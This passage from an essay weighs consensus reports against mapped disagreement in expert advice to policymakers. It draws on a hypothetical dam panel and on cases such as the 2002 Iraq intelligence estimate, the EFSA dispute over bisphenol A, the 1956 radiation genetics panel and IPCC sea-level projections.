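If a panel endorses the acid theory, funders may stop supporting the four laboratories, which is a reason to publish the rival view and the results that favour it. But all ten laboratories in the example agree on the odds, so a panel could report those odds unanimously and recommend funding both lines of work. The argument also applies better to research than to many policy decisions, such as whether to repair a dam, where a minister can't divide the effort between the options.

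### How much evidence is enough

Scientists rarely prove a hypothesis, so they have to decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept it. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that this decision depends on how serious a mistake would be. A manufacturer should want stronger evidence that a drug is free of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Philosophers use Carl Hempel's term "inductive risk" for the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.

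Suppose the ministry asks two outside reviewers whether the dam's core is leaking. They study the same measurements, agree about all of them, and both put the chance of a leak at 30 per cent. But the ministry's form allows only "yes" or "no". To cause the least expected harm, a reviewer should answer "yes" when the chance of a leak is greater than

harm of a false alarm ÷ (harm of a false alarm + harm of a missed leak).

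The two reviewers reason correctly from the same data but reach different answers. One thinks about the town below the dam and considers a missed leak nine times as bad as a false alarm. Her threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10 per cent, so she answers "yes". The other thinks about the farms that would lose their water if the ministry emptied the reservoir for nothing. He considers the two errors equally bad, so his threshold is 50 per cent and he answers "no".

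If the two engineers had to issue one answer, one of them would have to accept the other's view of which harm matters more, and the minister would never learn that they disagreed about this. A report setting out both positions would show her that they agree about the dam but disagree about how much the town matters relative to the farms, which she has a better claim to decide than either engineer.

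Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists should report the probability and leave the decision to others. That works well here, because both reviewers can sign a statement giving the chance as 30 per cent, and on this point that consensus serves the minister as well as a map would. But experts often have to make similar choices before they have a number. Suppose one gauge gave strange readings during a storm, and the chance of a leak is 30 per cent with those readings and 12 per cent without them. The engineer who fears a missed leak has more reason to keep the readings. Heather Douglas found a real case in research on dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver three times and counted different numbers of tumours. Someone who especially fears missing a cause of cancer may count a borderline slide as a tumour, and that choice affects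 every probability later calculated from the count.

Inductive risk doesn't justify every influence of values on experts. Sandman (2017) observes that experts in policy controversies tend to fall into camps, and that their judgements of what is important seem to shape their views of what is true. An engineer can reasonably demand stronger evidence before emptying a reservoir because emptying it is costly, but the cost of repairs doesn't justify concluding that the dam's core is sound. Readers can tell which she has done only if she states what standard of evidence she used and why.

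### What a minister can do with a map

In 1999 Unilever paid for Stirling and his colleagues to study how leading British advisers judged genetically modified (GM) crops against other options, from organic farming to GM crops under voluntary controls. They used multicriteria mapping, in which people score and weight each option, to show how the ranking depends on their priorities. Several civil servants told Stirling that such results would be "absolutely no use" in making policy. But when he presented them to Mo Mowlam, the responsible cabinet minister, she welcomed having the alternatives laid out.

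Stirling concludes that the resistance came from the people around the minister. But this is his own account of one meeting where he presented, and he doesn't say that Mowlam made a better decision because of it. He also sat on the panel for the government's 2003 review of GM science, which reported gaps in knowledge and divergent views. He thinks the review's openness helped supporters and critics work together, because neither side had to lose. The minutes record covert attempts to damage his career. By 2010 the government hadn't repeated the experiment.

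Whether a map helps depends on what the minister can do with its conditions. Suppose repairing the dam costs £5 million and prevents a failure that would cost £100 million, so repair is worthwhile if the chance of failure is above 5 per cent. She should repair the dam if the core is leaking and leave it alone if the water is rain. The dye test would show which is true. If she thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the core is leaking, her best choice without the test is to repair, at £5 million. With the test, she would repair half the time and leave the dam alone the other half, at an expected loss of £2 million, for an average of £3.5 million. The test is therefore worth up to £1.5 million to her, ignoring the small risk of failure while she waits.

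If she gives the leak only a 10 per cent chance, her best choice without the test is to do nothing, at an expected loss of £3.8 million. The test cuts that expected loss to £2.3 million, so it is again worth £1.5 million. It is worth at least that much for any probability between 10 and 50 per cent, so she should buy it whichever engineers are right.

A map of the disagreement is much less useful when no test can give a result in time. She should leave the dam alone at 10 per cent and repair it at 50 per cent, but she can't work out from two conditional statements which figure to believe. Even the Bank of England's committee, after setting out its members' reasons, votes on a single interest rate.

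### Choosing what goes on the map

A panel that wants to publish disagreements must first decide which ones deserve space. Van der Sluijs and colleagues list disputes that IPCC summaries failed to show, including one over the relative roles of the sun and humans in observed and projected climate trends. By then the IPCC had judged it very likely that human emissions caused most of the warming since the mid-twentieth century, and Oreskes had found no dissent in her sample of research papers. Many climate scientists would have said that giving this dispute a prominent place in a summary misled readers. Van der Sluijs and colleagues acknowledge the general danger, warning that openness can hide what scientists agree on.

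A panel that maps disagreement still has to judge which positions are reasonable, because companies and campaigners can produce dissent to delay a decision, and even sincere experts hold some views for poor reasons. The panel's members may disagree about which positions are reasonable too. If they exclude a view because most of them reject it, they are relying again on the consensus that mapping was meant to replace.

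A panel that sets out competing positions needs less agreement among its members than one that seeks consensus. An engineer who puts a dam's chance of failure at 2 per cent can accept that the case for 20 per cent is competent and deserves an answer without thinking it correct. But she must still set a standard for inclusion, and that choice also carries inductive risk. A strict standard would probably have kept the bacterial theory of ulcers out of a medical report in 1970, while a loose one lets in views with almost no evidence. The right standard depends on whether a missed warning or a false one would do more harm, and the panel's members may disagree about that as much as about the dam.

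## Positions between the two: recorded dissent, agreement about the disagreement, and separate expert judgements

A panel has options between one agreed text and a full map of its disagreements. It can publish a majority view with the dissents beside it, or agree on a description of what divides its members. The organisers can also skip the joint text and publish each expert's judgement separately.

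### Letting a view stand

The philosopher John Beatty complained in 2006 that expert committees mask their disagreements by "jointly accepting" a position. This is close to Gilbert's idea that a group can believe something its members doubt. Overcoming Bias' *Masking Expert Disagreement* quotes two reasons Beatty considered for masking disagreement, paternalism and protecting the experts' status. The geneticists who hid their dispute about radiation had the same motives.

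With Alfred Moore, Beatty proposed a remedy in *Should We Aim for Consensus?* (2010). They call it deliberative acceptance. Members agree to let a view stand as the group's because they think the discussion was good enough to entitle the group to one. They don't have to believe the view, and the panel tells its readers which doubts remain. The dam panel might write:

> The panel puts the chance of failure within thirty years at 1 to 3 per cent. All nine members agree to let this stand as the panel's view and think their arguments received a fair hearing. Two members put the chance at about 20 per cent, because they believe the extra water is coming through the core. One thinks the gauges are too unreliable to support any figure.

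The minister gets a single answer and learns who doubts it. Beatty and Moore put most weight on the statement about a fair hearing. They build on Elster's remark that a dissenting minority would make him trust a decision more. If two engineers still disagree after weeks of discussion but accept that the others listened, the minister has some reason to think the members really argued. The members of a unanimous panel might have argued too, or the junior ones might have followed the chair.

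But outsiders can't easily check that statement. An engineer who felt ignored may still sign it because she hopes to sit on the next panel.

In *Minority Reports*, Dang (2023) argues that dissenters should write their own text whenever a scientific group can't agree. A majority report alone can hide conflicts between lines of evidence, but readers with both reports can see what the majority had to reject. The prospect of a published dissent may also improve the majority's work. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg said that nothing did more to make a Supreme Court justice refine an opinion than an impressive dissent. Dang adds that dissenters who can publish their objections have less reason to resign. The Many Smiles Collaboration, in which 21 laboratories tested whether facial expressions affect happiness, recruited believers and sceptics and promised at the start to publish any substantial dissent.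 No separate dissent was needed, because the main text had room for the remaining disagreements.

Experts may also have the right to dissent but not use it. From 1977 to 2013 the US National Institutes of Health convened panels on contentious medical questions and allowed minority reports, modelled on the Supreme Court's. Dang counts more than 160 consensus reports and only three minority reports. She considers the programme an encouraging precedent, but the topics were chosen for being contentious and the dissent rate was below 2 per cent. The panels may have resolved nearly all their disagreements, or members may have thought a dissent wasn't worth the trouble. Readers who assume the first may overestimate how much the members agreed.

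### Dissent in the German Council of Economic Experts

Germany's economic advisers dissent much more often. The Bundestag's *Act on the Appointment of a Council of Experts on Economic Development* (1963) set up a council of five independent economists to assess the economy periodically for the government and the public. Members can't belong to the government or a legislature. The law gives them four objectives to consider (stable prices, high employment, balanced foreign trade and steady growth) and lets them decide how to weight these. As the German Council of Economic Experts (2019) explains, one or two members may prefer different weights or read the data differently, and in either case the law entitles them to include a dissenting opinion in the report, even if the majority objects.

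*Minority Positions in the German Council of Economic Experts* examines how the council's members voted between 1971 and 2011. The best predictor of dissent in the study was nomination by the trade unions. Union nominees were about 70 percentage points more likely to vote against the majority.

When readers can predict a dissent from who was appointed, they learn little from it about who is right. Suppose a member dissents 80 per cent of the time when the majority is wrong and 70 per cent of the time when it is right. Her dissent multiplies the odds that the majority is wrong by only 0.8 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.1. Her agreement would be more informative, since it multiplies the odds that the majority is right by 0.3 ÷ 0.2, or 1.5.

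The dissenting economist's reasons may be useful even if her vote isn't. If she writes that she accepts the majority's forecast but cares more about employment than about prices, a finance minister learns that the economists differ over values, which he can weigh for himself. If she disputes the forecast, he can ask the other four to respond to her objections.

### The 2002 estimate on Iraq

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies completed a joint classified estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. In its *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002), the majority judged that Iraq, if left unchecked, would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade. A note beside that judgement directed readers to an alternative view from the State Department's intelligence bureau. The bureau believed that Saddam Hussein wanted nuclear weapons but did not think the evidence made a compelling case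 that he was running a full programme to get them. It declined to predict when he might succeed.

Much of the argument was about aluminium tubes that Iraq had been trying to buy. Most agencies thought Iraq wanted them for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The Energy Department, whose laboratories employ centrifuge specialists, thought the tubes were probably for something else. The State Department accepted that judgement and suggested they were for artillery rockets. Unlike the State Department, the Energy Department shared the majority's view that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme, and objected only to using the tubes as evidence for it.

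Officials with access to the classified text could find these dissents. Energy's objection appeared next to the majority's claim about the tubes, and State's alternative view came at the end of the key judgements. State's doubts about reports that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa were harder to find because they were in an annex.

The CIA also published an unclassified version that October. It did not mention the dissents of the State Department, the Energy Department or the Air Force, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2004). Where agencies had disagreed, the public text used "most analysts assess" or "most analysts believe", and it explained only once why "some" analysts thought otherwise. The CIA also removed a box showing the agencies' level of confidence in their judgements, which was low for some.

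"Most analysts" may have been an accurate count, but the phrase hid the fact that the department with the centrifuge specialists was among those with doubts about a centrifuge part. This is a good reason for a map of disagreement to name who holds each view. The public could not read the State Department's dissent until July 2003, four months after the invasion, when the White House released excerpts. The Australian Parliament's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* underlines the words missing from the first public version.

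The dissent also disappeared from some later official papers. The Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* reports that the CIA's analysis of Iraq's December 2002 weapons declaration left out the State Department's doubts about the African uranium. When the CIA's director, George Tenet, defended the estimate, he wrote that his agencies encouraged dissent and reflected it in alternative views (CIA, 2003). The classified estimate did include such views, but the paper the public had read did not.

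Yet leaving out the dissents can't explain the whole failure. Waas (2006) reports in *What Bush Was Told About Iraq* that President Bush received a one-page summary in early October 2002 that included the Energy and State Departments' dissent about the tubes. His administration kept citing the tubes as evidence of a nuclear programme. A Senate committee later concluded that the available intelligence had pointed to conventional rockets.

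Recorded dissent also could not correct a mistake that all the agencies shared. None of them dissented from the key judgement that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, but inspectors found no stockpiles after the invasion. The agencies also wrote the estimate in about three weeks, and in Beatty and Moore's terms, a dissent is a sign of good discussion only if the members had time to discuss the question.

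A rule that protects minority statements should therefore cover every version of a report, especially the short one that most people read. European Union law on food safety meets this standard only in part. The scientific panels of the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) decide by majority and must record minority views in their minutes or opinions. EFSA must include those views when it publishes an opinion, but the law doesn't stop press officers from summarising the result as what "most experts" think.

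### Agreement about the disagreement

A minority statement sets out one side's objections in that side's own words. The majority may think it misrepresents them or is nonsense. Meta-consensus requires more of both sides, who keep their opinions but must agree on which positions are reasonable, what divides them and which evidence counts.

*Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals* (Dryzek and Niemeyer, 2006) distinguishes three kinds of meta-consensus, or agreement about the disagreement. Normative meta-consensus means that people accept each other's values as legitimate, even if they would rank them differently. Epistemic meta-consensus means that they accept the disputed beliefs as relevant and reasonable to hold. Preference meta-consensus means that they agree on which options are acceptable and on what scale to compare them.

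Their example is the Bloomfield Track, a road through World Heritage rainforest in northern Australia. They describe three groups:

| Group | What matters most | What they believe about the road | What they want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatists | The local community | It helps the community | Keep it |
| Preservationists | The rainforest | It harms the rainforest | Close it |
| Optimists | The rainforest, though the community matters too | It helps the rainforest, for example because tourists come to care about it | Keep it |

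The Optimists want the same outcome as the Pragmatists, but their main value is the one the Preservationists hold. A vote on whether to keep the road would hide this, as well as the fact that evidence about tourism might change the Optimists' minds but probably not the Pragmatists'.

All three groups have normative meta-consensus, since nobody is hostile to the forest or to the local people. For preference meta-consensus, they could agree that the question is how much access vehicles should have. The five options then form a scale: seal the road, upgrade it with gravel, stabilise its steep slopes, leave it alone or close it. Each person has a favourite and likes the other options less the further they are from it. When everyone's preferences have this shape and the number of voters is odd, one option always beats each of the others in a majority vote. Without this shape, majorities can prefer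 gravel to closure, closure to sealing and sealing to gravel, so the result depends on the order of the votes.

A citizens' jury of twelve considered the road. At the start, no option was the first choice of more than four jurors. By the end, seven wanted to close it, so discussion brought them closer together without producing a consensus.

Meta-consensus is easier to reach than consensus because nobody has to give up a belief, but it isn't always available. Dryzek and Niemeyer give the example of genetically modified crops, where supporters and opponents don't accept each other's kinds of evidence as legitimate. A minister most needs an agreed description of what divides the sides in disputes like this. Any meta-consensus also excludes some positions, such as what Dryzek and Niemeyer call "crackpot science", so it needs a standard for inclusion, as a map does.

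### Article 30 and the dispute over bisphenol A

European food law requires something close to agreement about the disagreement when scientific bodies reach different conclusions. Under Article 30 of Regulation 178/2002, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) must look out for scientific opinions that conflict with its own. If it finds one, it must contact the other body, share the relevant information and try to resolve the difference. If they can't resolve it, the two must write and publish a joint report on what they dispute and why.

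The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) wrote a joint report on their disagreement over bisphenol A, a chemical that can pass into food from plastics and can linings (EMA, 2023). In 2023 EFSA cut its estimate of how much a person can safely consume every day for life from 4,000 nanograms per kilogram of body weight to 0.2, a 20,000-fold reduction. EMA, which deals with the chemical in medicine packaging, disagreed. Experts from the two agencies met in November 2022 and wrote the report after they failed to agree.

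The two agencies agree on much of the evidence. Both accept that mice exposed to bisphenol A before birth had more Th17 cells, a type of immune cell, in their spleens. Both may use an early biological change like this to set a limit, provided it has a causal link to disease. They disagree about how much evidence of that link is enough. EFSA relies on the overall weight of many studies connecting Th17 cells with inflammatory diseases such as psoriasis and asthma. The medicines agency wants direct evidence that the change in cells leads to illness, and thinks nobody has produced it. It adds that a large American research programme found no harm to the immune system at low doses. EFSA replies that this programme never examined Th17 cells in mice.

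Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) also disagrees with EFSA about bisphenol A. It considers a daily intake of 200 nanograms per kilogram of body weight safe, which is 1,000 times EFSA's limit. For a person weighing 70 kilograms, that is 14,000 nanograms a day rather than 14. The BfR attributes part of the gap to the study EFSA used to convert doses for mice into doses for people, which measured blood levels in only one or two animals at a time, for one hour after dosing. The BfR prefers two studies that took measurements over 24 hours, and says that EFSA's choice of study alone makes its limit 10 to 100 times too low. It also objects that the laboratory in EFSA's key study kept its mice in polycarbonate cages, which can release bisphenol A, so nobody knows what dose the animals received.

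These documents contain four parts of a full map: the positions, who holds them, their grounds and the cruxes. The British Committee on Toxicity was able to summarise both disputes point by point. The missing part is the evidence that would decide between the positions. The medicines agency says in general terms what would satisfy it, but the joint report doesn't propose an experiment or say what EFSA would conclude from a negative result. Opponents in an adversarial collaboration would have to agree on such a test before they started.

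The agencies also reached only a partial meta-consensus, because they agree about what divides them but not about which evidence counts. They attribute their disagreement to different purposes, methods and definitions of harm, so more data on mice might not have resolved it. The European Commission still had to choose, and in December 2024 it banned bisphenol A from most materials that touch food.

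EU legislators regard reports like this as a last resort. *Regulation (EU) 2025/2457* (2025), which rewrote Article 30, says that agencies should try to avoid divergent opinions because these have created uncertainty for businesses and reduced public trust. It gives no evidence for the loss of trust. The new text calls for more detail when agencies fail to agree, including differences in method. It also lets the Commission ask the European Chemicals Agency for a proposal in some disputes between EU bodies over whether a substance meets the legal criteria for a hazard. Agencies under this pressure to agree may bargain over a number before outsiders learn that they disagreed.

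### Asking each expert separately

Negotiating a text also lets members influence each other before anyone has recorded what they think. Expert elicitation, a structured interview in which an expert turns what she knows into probabilities, avoids this problem.

Granger Morgan and David Keith used the method with 16 leading American climate scientists and published the results in 1995 as *Subjective Judgments by Climate Experts*. One of their questions was about climate sensitivity, the eventual rise in the average global temperature if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubles. An elicitation of this kind goes roughly as follows:

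1. The interviewers define the quantity so precisely that someone who knew the whole future could state it as a number. "How serious is warming?" fails this test and climate sensitivity passes.
2. They send the expert background material and warn her about common errors, especially overconfidence.
3. They ask her to talk through the science before she gives any numbers. In the climate study, the experts also judged how much different factors contributed to the uncertainty.
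4. They ask for the extremes first, because people who start with a best guess tend to stay too close to it. If she says the warming couldn't exceed 5°C, they ask her to imagine that it turned out to be 6°C and to explain how. If she can, she usually raises her limit.
5. They fill in the middle with questions such as "What is the chance that it is above 3°C?" and draw a curve from her answers. She looks at the curve and corrects it until it matches what she believes.
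6. They publish her curve beside those of the other experts.

On climate sensitivity, 15 of the 16 experts gave broadly similar answers, with wide, overlapping ranges. The remaining expert expected warming of well under 1°C and was much more certain of his estimate than most of his colleagues were of theirs. The experts disagreed more about other quantities, such as how the temperature difference between the equator and the poles would change. Morgan and Keith concluded that, climate sensitivity aside, scientists disagreed more than consensus documents often conveyed. Some experts thought that further research might increase their uncertainty.

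At the time, the IPCC gave the range for climate sensitivity as 1.5 to 4.5°C, without a probability. A reader couldn't tell from this how likely the authors thought a value above 4.5°C was, or whether one of them rejected the whole range, whereas sixteen separate curves show both.

A minister given separate expert judgements still has to decide which expert's curve to use. Keith argued against averaging the curves in *When Is It Appropriate to Combine Expert Judgments?* (1996). The share of experts who hold a view isn't the probability that it is right. Interviewers often choose people to cover the range of opinion, so one sceptic among 16 doesn't show that a sixteenth of the field is sceptical, let alone that the sceptic has a one-in-sixteen chance of being correct. Keith advised working out the decision separately with each expert's figures to see whether the differences matter.

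Suppose the dam's failure would cost £1 billion instead of £100 million. The £5 million repair is then worthwhile if the chance of failure is above 0.5 per cent. All eight engineers who gave an estimate put the chance higher than that, so the minister should repair the dam whoever is right. If failure would cost £100 million, six of the eight estimates are too low to justify the repair, and she still has to decide whom to believe.

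Separate interviews also have the disadvantage that experts don't hear each other's arguments, as they would on a panel. An engineer who has never heard the argument about rain on the hillside can't answer it, and some of the differences between two curves may come from a paper that only one of the experts has read. The interviewers can record the engineer's reasoning, but they can't show that it would hold up under her colleagues' questions.

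### Delphi and Policy Delphi

A Delphi survey lets experts consider each other's arguments without meeting. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American defence research institute, developed it in the 1950s. The organisers send every expert the same questions, collect the answers anonymously and return a summary, usually the middle answer and the spread. Experts whose answers are far from the middle give their reasons. Everyone can then revise their answers, and the process repeats until the answers stop changing. Anonymity makes it easier for experts to change their minds and discourages them from deferring to the most senior person. The method is still used, including in a 2026 study of AI.

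In an early trial, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer asked seven experts how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cut American arms production by a given amount. The first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, and after five rounds of questions they ranged from 167 to 360. Some of this convergence probably came from useful information the experts had exchanged about the targets. But an expert who learns that her answer is far from the middle may also change it because she is alone, and the final figures look the same either way. By the earlier arithmetic, seven answers that converged after feedback are weaker evidence than seven that agreed from the start.

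Murray Turoff designed the Policy Delphi, which he described in 1970, to find the strongest opposing views on a question. He assumed that a decision-maker wants an informed group to set out the options and the evidence, not to make the decision. The organisers start with a list of issues and possible responses, and participants can add to it. Participants then rate how desirable and feasible each response is, how important each argument is, and how far they trust it. Turoff left out the neutral answer, so participants have to take a side.

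In a Policy Delphi, the organisers then look for items on which the answers split into opposing groups. In the next round, they ask each group why it answered as it did, and the other participants rate those reasons. In an ordinary Delphi, they would try to narrow the gap instead. If the dam engineers took part, they might all rate the source of the seepage as very important but disagree about whether rain explains it. The organisers would report that disagreement as the crux. If one group rated repair as undesirable because of its cost, and the other rated it as necessary to protect the town, the organisers would have found a difference in values.

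This comes closer to a full map than anything else in this section, but participants are normally anonymous, so the minister can learn that two participants believe the core is leaking without learning that both are geologists. The organisers also have considerable power because they decide which comments count as the same argument and how to word it for the next round. If they shorten "the seepage has grown every year, including the dry ones" to "concern about seepage", participants will no longer be rating the original argument.

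## Does seeking consensus hide what decision-makers need to know?

The dam panel's consensus statement hides that two members put the chance of failure at 20 per cent. But a report can also leave out a danger for reasons unrelated to consensus. Suppose the valley has earthquakes and the panel never mentions them. The ministry may have asked only about seepage, or there may be no usable model of how an old clay core behaves in an earthquake. A panel that published all its disagreements could have left earthquakes out for the same reasons.

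Seeking consensus causes an omission only if some panel members held the missing view, the panel's rules allowed it in the report, and it would have appeared if the members hadn't needed to agree. Critics of consensus panels rely on a few well-known cases, not all of which meet these conditions.

### The geneticists' report of 1956

In the mid-1950s, when fallout from bomb tests was alarming Americans, the US National Academy of Sciences set up a panel on the genetic effects of radiation. Its 16 members included most of the leading American geneticists. The panel recommended that people receive, on average, no more than 10 roentgens (a unit of radiation exposure) from man-made sources by age 30.

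The members agreed that radiation causes mutations, that nearly all detectable mutations are harmful, and that the harm rises in proportion to the total dose, so no dose is completely safe. They disagreed about how to measure the harm. According to *Of Epistemes and Insects*, James Crow, who sat on the panel, later wrote that the main dispute was over an argument by Hermann Muller, another member. Muller reasoned that a harmful mutation stays in the population until it makes somebody die early or have fewer children. A mild mutation therefore lasts longer and reaches more people, so it eventually does as much damage as a severe one. He concluded that geneticists could measure the total damage by counting mutations. Many of his colleagues thought it misleading to equate human welfare with reproductive success. Some preferred to count children born with recognisable defects.

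The two methods gave very different figures for a dose of 10 roentgens. Six members estimated how many new mutations the US population would pass on to the next generation. Their best estimates clustered around 5 million, but each thought the true figure might be ten times higher or lower, a range of roughly 500,000 to 50 million. The other method predicted about 50,000 extra children with inherited defects in the first generation. Much of the hundredfold gap between 5 million and 50,000 comes from counting mutations in one case and affected children in the other.

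The members were also unsure how much radiation would double the natural mutation rate. Estimates ran from 5 to 150 roentgens, and several experienced geneticists favoured 30 to 80. The recommended limit would raise the mutation rate by 7 per cent if the doubling dose was 150 roentgens, but would triple it if the dose was 5.

The panel printed all these figures, so it hid less than its reputation suggests. It also reported that some geneticists considered the count of mutations meaningless, and explained why. But it didn't name the six members or give their separate estimates, and it repeatedly assured readers that geneticists were unanimous on the fundamentals. It also didn't show how it derived a limit of 10 roentgens from such uncertain estimates, so officials couldn't tell whether 5 or 20 would have been just as defensible.

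John Beatty's *Masking Disagreement among Experts* (2006) explains this as the members' choice between reaching a consensus and accurately reporting how far they disagreed, both of which they valued. In a passage quoted by Overcoming Bias, Beatty notes that experts with a good record of past advice can still point to it when they disagree, but those without one may need to play down their disputes to win the public's confidence. Human radiation genetics was a young field with little record to point to.

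Edward Calabrese, a toxicologist, makes the much more serious charge of falsification. In *Cancer risk assessment foundation unraveling*, he uses the panel's letters and transcripts to argue that members produced "wildly divergent" estimates of how many children would suffer over as many as ten generations. He says they withheld these estimates because the spread would have undercut their recommendation to stop assuming that low doses are safe. He and others asked the journal *Science* to retract the panel's article, but its editor refused in 2015. Atomic Insights published his protest in *Calabrese details reasons he is not satisfied with Science Magazine’s “final” answer* (2015).

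Jan Beyea reviewed the same history in *Lessons to be learned from a contentious challenge to mainstream radiobiological science* and found that the panel had not suppressed any calculations. Beyea also found that the evidence available at the time overwhelmingly supported the view that harm is proportional to dose, and that the accusation of bias was based on a misreading of the texts. Calabrese supports hormesis, the theory that small doses of a harmful agent can be beneficial. The US Air Force and the ExxonMobil Foundation have funded his research on dose and response, though he says they did not fund this paper.

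The published article partly supports Beyea, since anyone who read it could see a hundredfold range. It doesn't show whether the panel left out even wider estimates. If Calabrese's charge is true, it would damage the panel's reputation more than its main conclusion, because a wide spread in estimates of the harm is not evidence that small doses are harmless. This is the clearest example in this section of consensus-seeking affecting what a panel published, and readers mostly lost detail about who believed what.

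### Sea level in the IPCC's 2007 report

In 2001 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by 9 to 88 centimetres by the end of the century. In 2007 it projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres. A coastal planner who compared the two ranges might have concluded that the danger had shrunk.

The new range for sea-level rise left out rapid changes in the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica. It mainly covered the expansion of seawater as it warms, the melting of mountain glaciers and the slow response of the ice sheets. But in early 2002 a large part of the Larsen B ice shelf, which floated beside the Antarctic Peninsula, had broken up within about a month. The shelf had been holding back the glaciers behind it, and once it was gone they flowed into the sea faster. Bigger shelves further south hold back parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet, which contains enough ice to raise the sea by about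 5 metres. The computer models of the time could not reproduce the collapse of a shelf or its effect on the glaciers behind it.

The IPCC stated in its summary that the range excluded rapid changes in ice flow, that faster flow could add 10 to 20 centimetres if it grew in step with warming, and that it could not rule out larger values or give an upper limit. Jessica O'Reilly, an anthropologist who studies the IPCC, calls this disclosure "wispy" in a 2022 chapter (O'Reilly, Vardy and colleagues, in *Processes*). A planner who remembered only the range could build a sea wall for 59 centimetres without knowing that the IPCC had declined to call that a maximum.

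Michael Oppenheimer, a climate scientist and a lead author of several IPCC reports, drew a general lesson from the case. Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007), in *The Limits of Consensus*, argued that governments now needed a full exploration of uncertainty more than they needed a consensus. Grist's *Climate change the limits of consensus* reprints much of their reasoning, which runs as follows:

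1. A panel that wants agreement concentrates on the outcomes its members expect and can calculate.
2. It tends to set aside processes that its models leave out, even when these could change the answer a great deal.
3. The chapters describe what is missing, but the summary shortens the warnings or drops them.
4. Policymakers and scientists then anchor on the numbers in the summary and underestimate the extremes.

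They thought the same thing had happened elsewhere in the IPCC's work. Its estimates of the extra carbon that warming would release came from models that left out the carbon in permafrost. Its estimates of the cost of cutting emissions came mostly from models in which climate policy did not speed up invention. Such models may overstate the cost, which suggests that consensus can err in either direction.

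Their historical example was the ozone layer. From 1974, scientists projected its decline with models of reactions between gases. Most researchers had dismissed reactions on surfaces such as those of cloud particles. Some scientists worried about these reactions, but assessments played down the doubt until 1985, when researchers reported a large seasonal hole over Antarctica. The missing reactions turned out to explain the hole.

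Oppenheimer and his co-authors wanted panels to use expert elicitation where models failed. They also proposed short reports on single topics, perhaps written by competing teams, and a full consensus assessment at most once a decade.

*A closer look at the IPCC report*, a reply printed in *Science* in January 2008, called several of their statements misleading, including the suggestion that a premature drive for consensus had led the IPCC's physical science group to understate the risk.

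Later history partly supports the reply. In 2013 the IPCC raised the top of its range to 98 centimetres for the highest emissions, though the dates it compared differ slightly from those of 2007. It attributed the increase mainly to better modelling of ice on land. The IPCC was still working by consensus, so missing models were much of the reason the 2007 figure was so low.

But they don't explain why the 2007 report gave no figure at all for a collapse in West Antarctica. The rules allowed its writers to use an exercise, published by David Vaughan and John Spouge in 2002, in which experts disagreed widely but together gave a 5 per cent chance that, within 200 years, West Antarctica would be raising the sea by at least a centimetre a year. O'Reilly, Naomi Oreskes and Oppenheimer later interviewed writers of the report and found that new observations had made them less sure about West Antarctica,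 but that the way the IPCC chose and grouped them had also made it harder to settle on a projection. When they couldn't agree on a number, they gave none, whereas an elicitation would have shown the minister several.

### A range that stayed the same for decades

In 1979 an American committee put climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, at 1.5 to 4.5°C. Two groups of modellers had produced results near 2°C and 4°C, and the committee added roughly half a degree on each side. The IPCC repeated the range in 1990, 1995 and 2001, although climate models had changed enormously.

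In *Anchoring Devices in Science for Policy* (1998), Jeroen van der Sluijs and three colleagues found that scientists had kept the numbers in the range but changed what they meant. The range could stand for the spread of model results or for the authors' judgement of where the true value lay. Modellers, economists and negotiators shared the same figure, but each group could interpret it differently. Changing it would have disrupted all three groups.

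The range may also have stayed the same because the evidence didn't justify narrowing it. The IPCC raised the lower limit to 2°C in 2007, then moved it back to 1.5°C in 2013 when some studies pointed to less warming. In 2021 it narrowed the likely range to 2.5 to 4°C, after researchers combined evidence from modern warming, ancient climates and the physics of clouds. The new range lies inside the old one, so for forty years the consensus gave ministers a fair idea of the most plausible values. For much of that time, however, it didn't give them the odds of a value above 4.5°C, which the separate interviews of 1995 did provide.

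The anchoring argument passes only part of the test. Some scientists certainly held views that the range concealed, but it is much harder to show that they would have changed the range if they hadn't needed their colleagues' agreement.

### The "least drama" hypothesis

In 2013 Brysse, Oreskes, O'Reilly and Oppenheimer proposed that climate scientists tend to understate their findings, "erring on the side of least drama", rather than exaggerate them as critics often claim. Scientists value restraint, scepticism and moderation, they argued, so an alarming result seems less scientific to them than a mild one, and they ask for stronger evidence before accepting it.

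The climate scientist James Hansen (2007) had described something similar. In 1978 John Mercer warned that burning fossil fuels could destroy the West Antarctic ice sheet. Hansen recalls that colleagues treated the people who called Mercer alarmist as more authoritative than Mercer, although it wasn't obvious who was right. Hansen also believed that scientists who played down the dangers won research money more easily. But these are one man's recollections, and he was arguing that the IPCC's sea-level figures were too low.

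Measurements give the hypothesis some support. From the early 1990s to the mid-2000s, sea level rose by about 3.3 millimetres a year, while the central projections in the IPCC's 2001 report implied about 2. Summer sea ice in the Arctic also shrank faster than most models had predicted.

Other projections overstated warming or its effects. In 1990 the IPCC expected warming of about 0.3°C per decade if emissions continued unchecked, but the rate has been closer to 0.2°C, partly because greenhouse gases built up more slowly than the scenario assumed. The IPCC's 2007 report wrongly said that Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues checked 17 temperature projections published since 1970 and found that 14 matched observed warming after adjusting for actual emissions and other influences on the climate.

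Brysse and her colleagues acknowledged cases of over-prediction but thought them less common. However, both they and their critics can pick examples after seeing how things turned out. A fair test would take every numerical projection in an old assessment and count the over-predictions and under-predictions.

Even if the hypothesis is right, it isn't mainly an argument against consensus. A scientist who lowers her estimate because she dislikes drama will probably do the same in a private interview, so a map of such estimates would have the same bias. Consensus increases the bias only if people are more cautious in a group than alone.

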